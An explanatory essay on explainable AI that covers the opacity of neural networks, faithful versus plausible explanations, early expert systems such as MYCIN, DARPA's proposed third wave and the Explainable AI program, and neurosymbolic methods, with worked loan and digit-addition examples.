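# Explainable AI and the opacity of neural networks: the proposed third wave and what current methods can deliver

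## Why the decisions of a neural network are hard to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why AI systems do what they do. Much of its recent work concerns neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. A training procedure, rather than a person, finds the rules a network follows. The rules take the form of a very long list of numbers, with no explanation attached. A bank, hospital or court that relies on a network may therefore know how often the network is right but be unable to explain a particular answer.

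### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple part, the unit. A unit takes some numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function that usually works as a kind of threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, a common version is:

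z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b
a = max(0, z)

The output a is the unit's activation. It stays at zero until the weighted sum becomes positive, and then rises with it.

Suppose a bank screened loan applications with a single unit. The inputs are income, debt and late payments, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 2, −3 and −1, the bias is 1, and any activation above zero means approval. An applicant with income 0.4, debt 0.9 and late payments 0.5 gets 0.8 − 2.7 − 0.5 + 1 = −1.4, so the bank refuses the loan. We can see from the arithmetic that debt was the main reason, since it lowered the total by 2.7 and late payments lowered it by only 0.5. The applicant would have got the loan with debt below about 0.43 and everything else unchanged.

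A neural network stacks units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. This lets the network represent relations that no single weighted sum can capture, but it also means that an input no longer has one fixed effect. For example, a toy network with two units, A = max(0, debt − income) and B = max(0, debt + income − 1), could give each applicant a score of 1 − 2A − B. For an applicant with debt 0.6 and income 0.2, an extra 0.1 of income raises the score by 0.2. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 0.8, the same extra 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. The weights are identical in both cases, but a different unit is above its threshold. Which unit that is depends on the whole input, so the effect of extra income can only be stated for a specific applicant.

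Nor does anyone choose the weights. Training starts from random values and runs the network on examples with known answers. A loss function L measures how wrong the outputs are. For every weight, the procedure calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it over a great many examples. Nothing in it favors weights that match ideas people already have. A unit in a middle layer may end up tracking something with a name, such as irregular income, or a mixture of things for which no word exists.

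Engineers can print every weight of a trained network and follow every multiplication, and they may still have no idea why it rejected the applicant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that people might want. The first is a model simple enough for a person to work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. The second is an intuitive meaning for each part of the model. The third is a guarantee about training, such as the proof that a linear model (one weighted sum) settles on a unique solution. A large network has none of these, because it can have billions of weights, most of its units have no intuitive meaning, and nobody can guarantee in advance that training will succeed on a new problem.

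Lipton sees this problem in other kinds of models too. A deep enough decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a single weight in a linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

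"How the machine 'thinks'", a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, separates three largely unrelated reasons people complain about "black box" algorithms. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the training to read code. And machine learning, at the scale that makes it useful, produces calculations that don't fit the way people reason, so even an expert with full access can't follow them.

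*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defense research agency DARPA, cites the computer scientist Ed Felten on the harm that trade secrecy does. It covers algorithms used in lending, hiring, insurance and sentencing, he says, and makes it difficult for outsiders to find their biases. A court order can end secrecy, and education can supply expertise, but neither would help with a calculation that its own designers can't interpret. From here on, opacity means only this last condition, in which people can see all of a system's numbers and still not know why it gave an output.

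### What would count as an explanation

A full list of a network's multiplications does not explain its decision. To find out what would count as an explanation, Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, drawing on philosophy and psychology. His main finding is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Following philosophers, Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the questioner had in mind the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

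A decision is easier to explain when it is contrasted with an alternative, called a foil. To explain why a program labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the wings and eyes. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an implied foil, and hold that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole causal chain. When a loan is refused, though, the foil is almost certainly approval. Miller concludes that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not enough to explain a decision, because someone still has to select the part that answers the question.

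Selecting what to include in an explanation is risky because the most convincing part may not be the part that affected the decision. A *justification* shows that a decision was good, but need not describe how it was made. "The applicant's debt is high, and people with high debts often default" could be an excellent reason to refuse a loan even if it played no role in the network's output. Lipton points out that people also give such justifications. For example, colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues like "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience could make them misleading, intentionally or not.

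*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that much of the field uses. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what in the model produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. So an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and a study that measures only how well users perform can't establish whether it is faithful.

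Miller allows that persuasion may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, for instance when a less likely but more convincing explanation would lead people to do something beneficial. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Their position seems right wherever someone uses the explanation to check the model, because a convincing but false explanation will hide the faults that the check should find.

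People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore shouldn't depend on people's approval. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

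### One refused loan, three explanations

If a large network had assessed the applicant whom the bank turned down, the applicant would want to know why that particular decision was a refusal rather than an approval. Lipton adds that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could prove false and gives the person some way to challenge them. "Your debts were 90% of your limit" qualifies, because the applicant can look up the figure and dispute it.

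The developer worries instead about whether the model will keep working. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount as before, which makes them no more likely to repay. A developer needs to know how heavily the model as a whole depends on inputs that people can manipulate like this. The developer's interests conflict somewhat with the applicant's, because applicants who are told exactly what to change can use that explanation to game the score.

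An auditor looking for racial discrimination has to compare many decisions. An accurate model can still treat groups unfairly, and a thousand refusal letters could each seem reasonable without revealing it. Mueller and colleagues note that explaining one case (a *local* explanation) gives people different information from explaining how the system works overall (a *global* one). A merely plausible explanation is least useful to the auditor, because the bank would presumably be willing to provide one.

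### What early expert systems could explain

Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, could give a faithful account of every decision. They belong to what DARPA calls the first wave of AI and ran on if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale, that it is *Neisseria*.

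MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the group then realized that doctors might like to see it in English. The rules were fairly simple to translate because they used only 60 basic expressions, each with a template for turning it into words. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the finished version. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal, which was to identify the organism. HOW showed the evidence behind a conclusion, which could include facts the doctor had supplied.

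These printouts were faithful, since they showed the rules MYCIN actually used, but they still left people dissatisfied. William Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with the rules. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the system didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. Nobody had recorded that fact because MYCIN could give correct advice without it. Other questions had no medical answer. If a student wondered why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the explanation might be that someone had entered one rule before the other.

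Adding the missing reasons is hard. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. There is also no natural place to stop, because an explanation of how tetracycline affects teeth can go down to chemical bonds. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies listeners when it connects with something they already understand, so a good explanation depends on the listener as well as the system.

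William Swartout met the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Its explanations came straight from its code, so they included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a thyroid condition to a list of "reasons of reduction", that were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended temporarily lowering a dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. To fix this, he had a second program write the advisor from medical facts and principles and record how each step followed from them.

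Users did value such reasons. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practicing auditors evaluate the output of an expert system and found that justification changed their attitudes toward it more than other types of explanation did. The group was small, and the change in attitude is evidence that the auditors were persuaded, not that they became better at telling good advice from bad.

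Neural networks make both halves of the problem worse. Mueller and colleagues observe that the early explanations were easy to produce because they more or less restated rules that people had written by hand. A network has no such rules to restate. Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. That isn't possible here either, because gradient descent produces no reasons to record, and a complete log of the training would contain only more numbers.

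## The proposed third wave of AI and what it promises

In the 2010s DARPA proposed that future AI systems should learn from data, as neural networks do, and still give reasons that people can follow. John Launchbury, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, explained the idea in 2017 in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He divided AI into three waves and placed such systems in the third, which had barely begun. Arati Prabhakar used the same three waves in *Powerful But Limited*, a slide presentation from her time as DARPA's director.

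### Launchbury's three waves

Launchbury rates each wave on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting (carrying knowledge from one level to another) and reasoning.

Launchbury calls the first wave *handcrafted knowledge*. Experts write down what they know about a subject as rules, and a computer works out what follows. In TurboTax, a program for preparing US tax returns, the rules come from tax lawyers and accountants. Such programs reason well about the facts they receive, but they can't learn, and they cope badly with the natural world. In 2004 DARPA challenged teams to send driverless cars across 150 miles of desert. No car got further than eight miles, and the vision systems had trouble telling a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars finished. Launchbury credits the change to machine learning and other methods that work with probabilities.

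*Statistical learning*, the second wave, includes neural networks. Launchbury describes these networks geometrically. Every possible picture is a point in a space with many dimensions. Pictures of different faces form different clumps, but the clumps are tangled together. Each layer of the network stretches and squashes the space a little, until the last layer has separated the clumps. This gives excellent perception but very little reasoning. There is also no explanation for an answer, because it depends only on where the picture's point ends up after the last layer.

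His main complaint is that these systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One of them captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which Launchbury thinks no person would have said of that picture. Another recognized a panda, but classified it as a gibbon with 99% certainty after an engineer added a distortion that people couldn't see. Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from conversation, within 24 hours because users deliberately fed it offensive messages and it began to produce its own.

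The third wave is *contextual adaptation*. Launchbury expects its systems to build explanatory models of real-world phenomena over time, and to use those models to perceive, reason and decide. When a present-day network labels a picture "cat", the only explanation available is that "cat" had the highest calculated probability. Launchbury would rather be told that the animal has ears, paws and fur. He also expects the third wave to need less data. A statistical system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read handwriting well, while a person may need one or two. Launchbury describes a program that models how the hand moves to form each character. To decide whether an unclear digit is a four or a nine, the program compares the image with what the movements for each would produce and picks the closer match.

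The handwriting program uses the hand movements to decide, so an explanation that cites them would be faithful. The explanation in the cat example might not be, because a separate program could learn to attach "ears, paws and fur" to every picture labeled "cat", whatever the network had used. It is also poor by Miller's standard, because dogs have ears, paws and fur too, so it doesn't explain why the label was "cat" rather than "dog".

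A system may also be able to explain the world without being able to explain its own outputs. David Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, list several projects as third-wave work, including Big Mechanism, which aimed to read cell biology publications, assemble fragments from them into causal models, and predict what happens when something disturbs a cell. Such a system might explain cells very well, but it would explain its own outputs only if it computed them from the causal model.

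### What DARPA funded

Gunning ran DARPA's Explainable AI program. According to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the agency formulated the program in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed questions that users of machine learning couldn't get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The program was for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue a lead a system had flagged, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

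Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network, or the way it learns, so that it picks up features people can understand. It also includes training a second network to generate explanations, much as networks generate captions for images.
- *Interpretable models* are structured or causal from the start. One early example was a method that learns lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached.
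- *Model induction* treats any model as a black box. The procedure varies the inputs, watches the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

Gunning and Aha say that the second network could do its job without identifying the features the original network relied on. Its explanations may therefore be plausible without being faithful. Captioning systems can also make mistakes, as Launchbury's baseball-bat example shows.

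Eleven teams in DARPA's program developed explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA planned to judge the systems by user satisfaction, by how well users understood the system and performed a task with it, and by whether they trusted it appropriately. As an extra, it would measure whether users could correct errors. None of these measures directly tests whether an explanation accurately describes how the system works. The closest is whether users can predict what the system will do next, since people with a false account of it should predict badly.

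Most of the program's work was on existing types of systems. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey written while the program was running, judged that it largely focused on post-hoc explanation and on individual decisions of deep learning models. There were exceptions, such as a team at the University of Texas at Dallas that worked with probabilistic logic. But explaining a trained image classifier after the fact is quite different from building a system that uses an explanatory model to recognize things.

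In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. The money covered "new and existing programs", with aims ranging from vetting security clearances within a week to reducing the power that AI consumes. People sometimes cite the full figure as the price of explainable AI, which is misleading. According to the bidders' briefing, DARPA had expected to spend $800,000 to $2 million a year on each Explainable AI team. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost roughly $35 million to $90 million over four years.

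According to DARPA's announcement, second-wave systems need large amounts of good training data, don't adapt to changing conditions, offer few guarantees of performance, and can't explain their results to users.

### The case for joining symbols and learning

In *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020), Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb argue, for several reasons, that the next AI systems will combine neural networks with symbolic logic. They had worked on such combinations for about two decades.

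One is extrapolation. Suppose a network has learned to copy its input, f(x) = x, from examples in a certain range. Nothing guarantees that it will copy numbers outside that range, whereas the written formula holds for every x. Similarly, a network can learn to recognize graphs that contain a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its training examples cover a limited range of sizes, but the definition applies to graphs of any size.

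D'Avila Garcez and Lamb support this with a point about logic. A system needs only one example to learn that *some* x has a property, ∃x P(x), but in theory it would have to see every case to establish from data that *every* x has it, ∀x P(x). Reasoning has the opposite difficulty. A reasoner can conclude from "every x has P" that any particular object has P, but it can't tell from "some x has P" which object does. So a learning system could adopt a general rule after a reasonable number of examples, and a symbolic system could apply that rule to new cases. If an exception turned up, the system would have to revise the rule.

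Proponents of the third wave also expect that once a network's knowledge is available in symbols, people can reuse it as a starting point for another task, and that a network that begins with known rules shouldn't need to learn them again from data. They quote the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who thinks the two most fundamental aspects of intelligent behavior are learning from experience and reasoning from what one has learned, and who wants a single account of knowledge that supports both. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) also proposes a hybrid approach. Marcus worries that even an extended set of deep learning tools won't produce robust intelligence, and wants systems that acquire abstract knowledge and use it to build and update internal models of the world.

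The last reason is explanation. A system that reasons in symbols can supply a trace of the steps that led to a conclusion, as MYCIN did. For a trained network, the plan is to extract symbolic rules and measure their *fidelity*, meaning how accurately they reproduce the network's outputs, rather than the correct answers. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many recent methods of explanation had stopped measuring fidelity, so an explanation could seem excellent and still be wrong. A provably *sound* method of extraction would be better, but the computation needed to guarantee soundness normally grows exponentially.

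They acknowledge that a large collection of rules may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network, and claim an advantage only for individual cases. The promised explanations depended on extracting knowledge from very large networks in a way that is both provably sound and efficient. Nobody had solved this problem, and they put it first on their list of challenges for the next decade.

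Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, restate the position in light of chatbots, arguing that the third wave of AI "will be neurosymbolic". Language models, they write, invent citations, fail at multiplication, and may solve a problem one day but fail the next when only the names in it have changed. They consider it too costly to repair such faults one at a time after training. They propose instead to "train a little, reason a little, repeat". Each round involves extracting what the network has learned, reasoning about it formally, and putting the results back into the network. However, they concede that language models have done much better than formal logic on tests of common sense, because common sense turned out to be easier to learn from data than to write down.

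### Two claims under one name

DARPA defines the third wave by what its systems should be able to do and leaves open how to build them, while the neurosymbolic program proposes a way to build them. The two ideas overlap, since Launchbury says that the first two waves need to come together, and some authors treat them as one. *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (Sheth and Thirunarayan, 2021), for example, takes the waves from DARPA and presents neurosymbolic systems as part of the third.

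Either claim could be true without the other. A purely neural system might some day adapt to new situations and explain itself faithfully, and a neurosymbolic system may explain very little. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, counts AlphaGo as neurosymbolic because Google DeepMind's Go-playing program combines a neural network with a search through explicit game positions. The paper adds that AlphaGo can't explain why a move is promising. AlphaGo's victories are therefore evidence that combining networks with symbols works, but not that the combination produces explanations.

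### Four promises that can be tested

Taken together, the two programs promise four things, each of which needs its own test:

- **The system explains itself.** Researchers can change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
- **It learns from little data.** They can plot accuracy against the number of training examples and compare the result with an ordinary network's.
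- **It transfers knowledge.** They can train it on one task or range of cases and test it on another.
- **It reasons reliably.** They can check the steps of its arguments, including arguments longer than any in its training.

Success at one of these goals doesn't imply success at the others. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) reviewed studies against a very similar list and concluded that "we are not there yet". The review began with the expectation that reasoning would be the means of achieving the other goals, but found no evidence of this in the studies. Researchers have also given the goals unequal attention. Of 43 papers examined in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), only seven dealt with learning from small data and eight with cases unlike the training data, while interpretability was the most common of the benefits considered.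 Both reviews are old, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, still describe the savings in data and the better generalization as hypotheses, despite some encouraging results in structured tasks.

Opacity directly affects only the first promise. We can measure how much data a system needs, or how well it does on a new task, without knowing how it works inside. An opaque network that learned to read handwriting from two examples would fulfill the promise about data. But opacity does make it harder to predict where transfer will fail, because people can't see which regularities the network has learned.

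Reliable reasoning only sometimes requires understanding the network. If a system writes out a formal proof, a proof checker can verify every step, so nobody needs to know how the network found it. Launchbury's low rating of learned systems' reasoning now looks outdated, since language models working with such checkers solve problems they couldn't solve alone. But when a system gives only an answer, a correct one may come from sound reasoning or from a shortcut that will fail next time, and telling these apart requires some way of seeing inside the network.

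### Objections and replies

The blog Conscious Entities, in *Third Wave AI?* (2018), called DARPA's initiative a possible "bad mistake". It described the scheme of waves as "a bit of a rhetorical trick" that turns a messy history full of dead ends into a simple sequence and makes the next stage look inevitable. The dates support this criticism. DARPA's 2018 announcement has the first wave starting in the 1960s and the second in the 1990s, while Tran and colleagues put them in the 1980s and the 2010s. They also trace neural networks back to a 1943 paper, well before either date for the first wave.

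The scheme is therefore weak as history. Launchbury could reply that he never described one wave as replacing another, since he calls rule-based systems still relevant and says that third-wave systems need much more work. His criticisms of second-wave systems, including the panda example, also don't depend on the history.

The blog's next objection is that we don't know how people recognize things, so it is unclear where a machine version that can explain itself would come from. The worry may extend beyond vision, since Clancey's doctors often couldn't say why their rules were correct. A person who mentions a cat's ears and paws may also be justifying a judgment they reached some other way.

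This is a reason not to model AI explanations on human ones, but it may not count against the whole project. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb distinguish between building systems that resemble the brain and building robust AI, and only the first requires a theory of human thought. The handwriting program needs a model of how pens move, but not of how people read. Engineers can also change a program and rerun it as often as they like, so they can hold its explanations to a stricter standard than anyone applies to people's.

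The most serious objection is that requiring explanations could limit what AI can do. People have to be able to understand an explanation, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. According to the blog, computers have already devised chess strategies that work but are too complicated for anyone to grasp intuitively. A rule that every step must be explainable would exclude these strategies, and might bring back the limits of handcrafted knowledge by "tying progress to things humans already get". Gunning and Aha also acknowledge that there seems to be an inherent tension between performance and explainability, although the graph they use to illustrate it is "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. The success of language models at common sense, where formal logic had struggled, also supports the objection.

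Neurosymbolic researchers reply that they want to restrict only part of the system. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that nobody will achieve AI by writing expert systems by hand, and they keep gradient descent for learning. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, a neural network can propose any step, and the proof checker Lean rejects the invalid ones. This preserves performance, but as Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge, AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result. The approach also works only where a checker can determine whether an answer is right. A bank has no such checker for its loan decisions, so an applicant who is refused still needs the reasons.

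## How neurosymbolic systems work and what they can explain

A neurosymbolic system can give faithful reasons for the steps its explicit rules carry out. The design determines how much of a decision those steps cover. In some systems, the rules run after the network. In others, the rules only influence the network's training, or researchers write them after training to describe what the network has learned.

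The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types in a 2020 lecture. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe them roughly as follows:

| Type | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network with symbols as input and output | Machine translation |
| 2 | A symbolic problem solver that calls on a network | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system that do different jobs and exchange results | DeepProbLog |
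| 4 | A network whose training examples or starting weights encode symbolic knowledge | A network that learns calculus from pairs of formulas |
| 5 | A network with logical rules in its loss function | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network that does full symbolic reasoning internally | None in 2020 |

Type 1 includes ordinary language models, so readers can infer little about a system's explanations from the label "neurosymbolic" alone. Reviewers also define the types differently. In *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi classify any network that calls on a reasoning module while it runs as type 6, and they warn that the types overlap.

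### A network that feeds a logic program

DeepProbLog joins neural networks to ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Its best-known test is adding two handwritten digits. The network takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A programmer supplies the rule for addition. The training data are pairs of images labeled only with the correct sum.

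Suppose the network reads image A as a 1 with probability 0.8 and as a 2 with probability 0.2. It reads image B as a 1 with probability 0.3 and as a 2 with probability 0.7. The sum can then be 3 in two ways, and the program adds up their probabilities:

P(sum = 3) = P(A = 1) × P(B = 2) + P(A = 2) × P(B = 1)
= 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

If 3 is the correct sum, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It would be zero if the program had given the correct sum a probability of 1.

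To reduce the loss, the program works backward from the sum to the digits. Given a sum of 3, the combination "A is 1 and B is 2" accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62 probability, so its own probability rises to about 0.90. The network had given only 0.8 to A being a 1 and 0.7 to B being a 2, so gradient descent pushes both figures toward 0.90. With the usual kind of output layer, the strength of each push equals the gap, which is about 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. The network therefore learns to read individual digits from a label that gives only their sum.

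This works even if the symbolic part is not itself a smooth function with a gradient, contrary to what Marra and colleagues call a common misconception. Gradient descent depends on how the probability of the correct sum changes with the network's readings, and adding 1 and 2 doesn't have to be a smooth operation for that change to be calculated. Another method, abductive learning, uses the program to infer which symbols would be consistent with the rules and the observations, and then trains the network on those symbols as if they were labels.

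The finished system can explain that the sum is 3 because A is a 1, B is a 2, and 1 + 2 = 3. It can also report that this combination had a probability of 0.56 and the alternative 0.06. The explanation is faithful to the addition, because the program computed the answer from these symbols. If someone changes the reading of A to 4, the answer changes to 6, as the explanation implies. But the explanation doesn't show why the network read image A as a 1. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that a trace of the symbolic steps does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

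That omission is minor for digits, since anyone can check the image, but it could be serious for a loan. Suppose a network classifies an applicant's income as stable or unstable from their bank statements, and a rule then rejects everyone whose income is classified as unstable. The bank could quote the rule accurately in its letter, but the rule wouldn't explain why the network classified the income as unstable, which the applicant would want to know.

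Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, try to narrow the gap by explaining the system in two stages. They first look for a set of symbols, none of them redundant, that guarantees the output whatever the other symbols are. They then explain only the network's readings of those symbols, one at a time. For example, if a program multiplied digits instead of adding them and the network read one image as a 0, the product would be 0 regardless of the other images, so only that reading would need an explanation. This keeps explanations short, but the second stage still involves explaining a neural network, with all the usual difficulties.

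Some systems have more than one opaque step. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* describes the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures. One network detects the objects, another translates the question into a short program, and a symbolic component runs the program on the objects. The system did about as well with 10% of the training images as its competitors did with all of them, although the images were synthetic and people had to design the programming language. People can inspect every step of the program, but if the second network mistranslates the question, the system will produce a valid trace of the answer to a different question.

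Businesses face a similar problem when they let a language model make judgments inside a formally specified process. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), an auditor needs to know why the system took a given step when it did, what evidence the model considered, and whether the result satisfied the formal constraints. By construction, the first question can be answered faithfully from the process record, but the model's account of its evidence may be unfaithful. No single technique covers all three questions. The paper recommends marking which parts of an explanation the system's structure guarantees and which are only a best effort.

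Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of images grows. Two images allow 100 combinations of digits, and ten images allow ten billion. In general, the task belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast method. Some programs compile the rules into a reusable circuit of additions and multiplications, but the circuit may grow exponentially. Others stop early and report a guaranteed range for the probability. The explanation then has to reflect that the program never examined some combinations.

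### Rules as part of the training loss

Logic Tensor Networks use rules to train a network, which can then run without the rules. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, so gradient descent can't make a false statement gradually truer. Logic Tensor Networks therefore give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1.

Take the rule that every penguin is a bird, ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)). For one photograph the network outputs 0.9 for "penguin" and 0.4 for "bird". Many-valued logic has several ways of defining the truth of "if a, then b". A simple one is min(1, 1 − a + b), which gives 0.5 here. The penalty is the amount by which the rule falls short of full truth:

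penalty = 1 − min(1, 1 − a + b) = max(0, a − b) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5

"Every" becomes an average over the training photographs, and training minimizes the sum of two terms:

L = L_labels + λ × (average penalty)

L_labels is the usual loss for wrong labels, and λ sets how much the rule counts. The network can reduce the penalty by raising its value for "bird", as the programmer presumably intended, or by lowering its value for "penguin". Both changes count equally in the formula. A network that never recognized a penguin would satisfy the rule perfectly, and only the labels prevent training from producing one.

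After training, users can enter other statements, such as "no penguin is a fish", and the system calculates how far the network's outputs satisfy them. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb consider this ability to query a network one of the method's main strengths. Such queries can give an auditor a useful global summary of how the network behaves on a set of photographs. According to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, one extension of the method could also draw conclusions from combinations of rules that had not appeared in training, but it needed a lot of computation once the logic became more expressive.

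None of this explains an individual output. The rule helped to shape the network's weights during training, but the network doesn't apply the rule when it labels a new photograph "bird", and it may have relied on the sky in the background. "It is a bird because it is a penguin, and all penguins are birds" would justify the label well but might not describe how the network reached it. Marra and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the symbolic part separate and running, so that people can inspect how the system used it.

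They also point out that a penalty makes a network more likely to follow a rule but doesn't force it to. The trained network may still break the rule in some cases where doing so improves accuracy, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the rule on new inputs. Designers who need a guarantee can add a *shield*, a separate program that checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks or repairs the ones that break it. The rule can faithfully explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the network proposed it. The guarantee also depends on perception, since a rule against driving into pedestrians won't protect someone the network has failed to detect.

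### Rules extracted from a trained network

Rule extraction is the search for rules that imitate a trained network. The rules' fidelity is the share of inputs for which they give the same output as the network.

In the toy loan network, units A = max(0, debt − income) and B = max(0, debt + income − 1) give a score of 1 − 2A − B. Suppose the bank approves every applicant who scores above zero. A crude extraction method might treat unit A as a switch that is on when debt exceeds income, and produce the rule "refuse if debt exceeds income". If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of debt and income, this rule agrees with the network for 69% of them. It is wrong about the rest because it ignores how strongly unit A is active. For example, an applicant with debt 0.5 and income 0.4 has a score of 0.8, so the network approves the loan, but the rule refuses it.

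The rule "refuse if debt exceeds income by at least 0.5" does much better, with a fidelity of 94%. It fails for some applicants with high debts and fairly high incomes, because unit B matters for them too. For example, an applicant with debt 0.95 and income 0.6 has a score of −0.25, so the network refuses the loan, although the rule would approve it. The rule cannot explain this refusal, despite its high average fidelity.

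Low fidelity is enough to reject an explanation, but even perfect fidelity would not prove that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what the network actually used. Suppose that in the bank's data, the applicants with high debt are the same applicants who have late payments. A rule that cites late payments could then match every decision of a network that looks only at debt. The rule and the network would disagree only when an applicant had one problem without the other.

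Extracting rules from deep networks brings a further difficulty, because errors build up from layer to layer. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe an efficient algorithm that extracts rules, each with a confidence value, from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network with one hidden layer that learns which inputs tend to occur together. Researchers can stack such networks and extract rules from each layer in turn, so that the conclusions of one layer's rules become the conditions of the next layer's. If each layer's rules were right for 95% of inputs, and errors were independent and always spoiled the final answer, the combined rules would be right for about 86% of inputs after three layers and 60% after ten. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb suspect that the knowledge in these networks is less neatly divided among the layers than the method requires.

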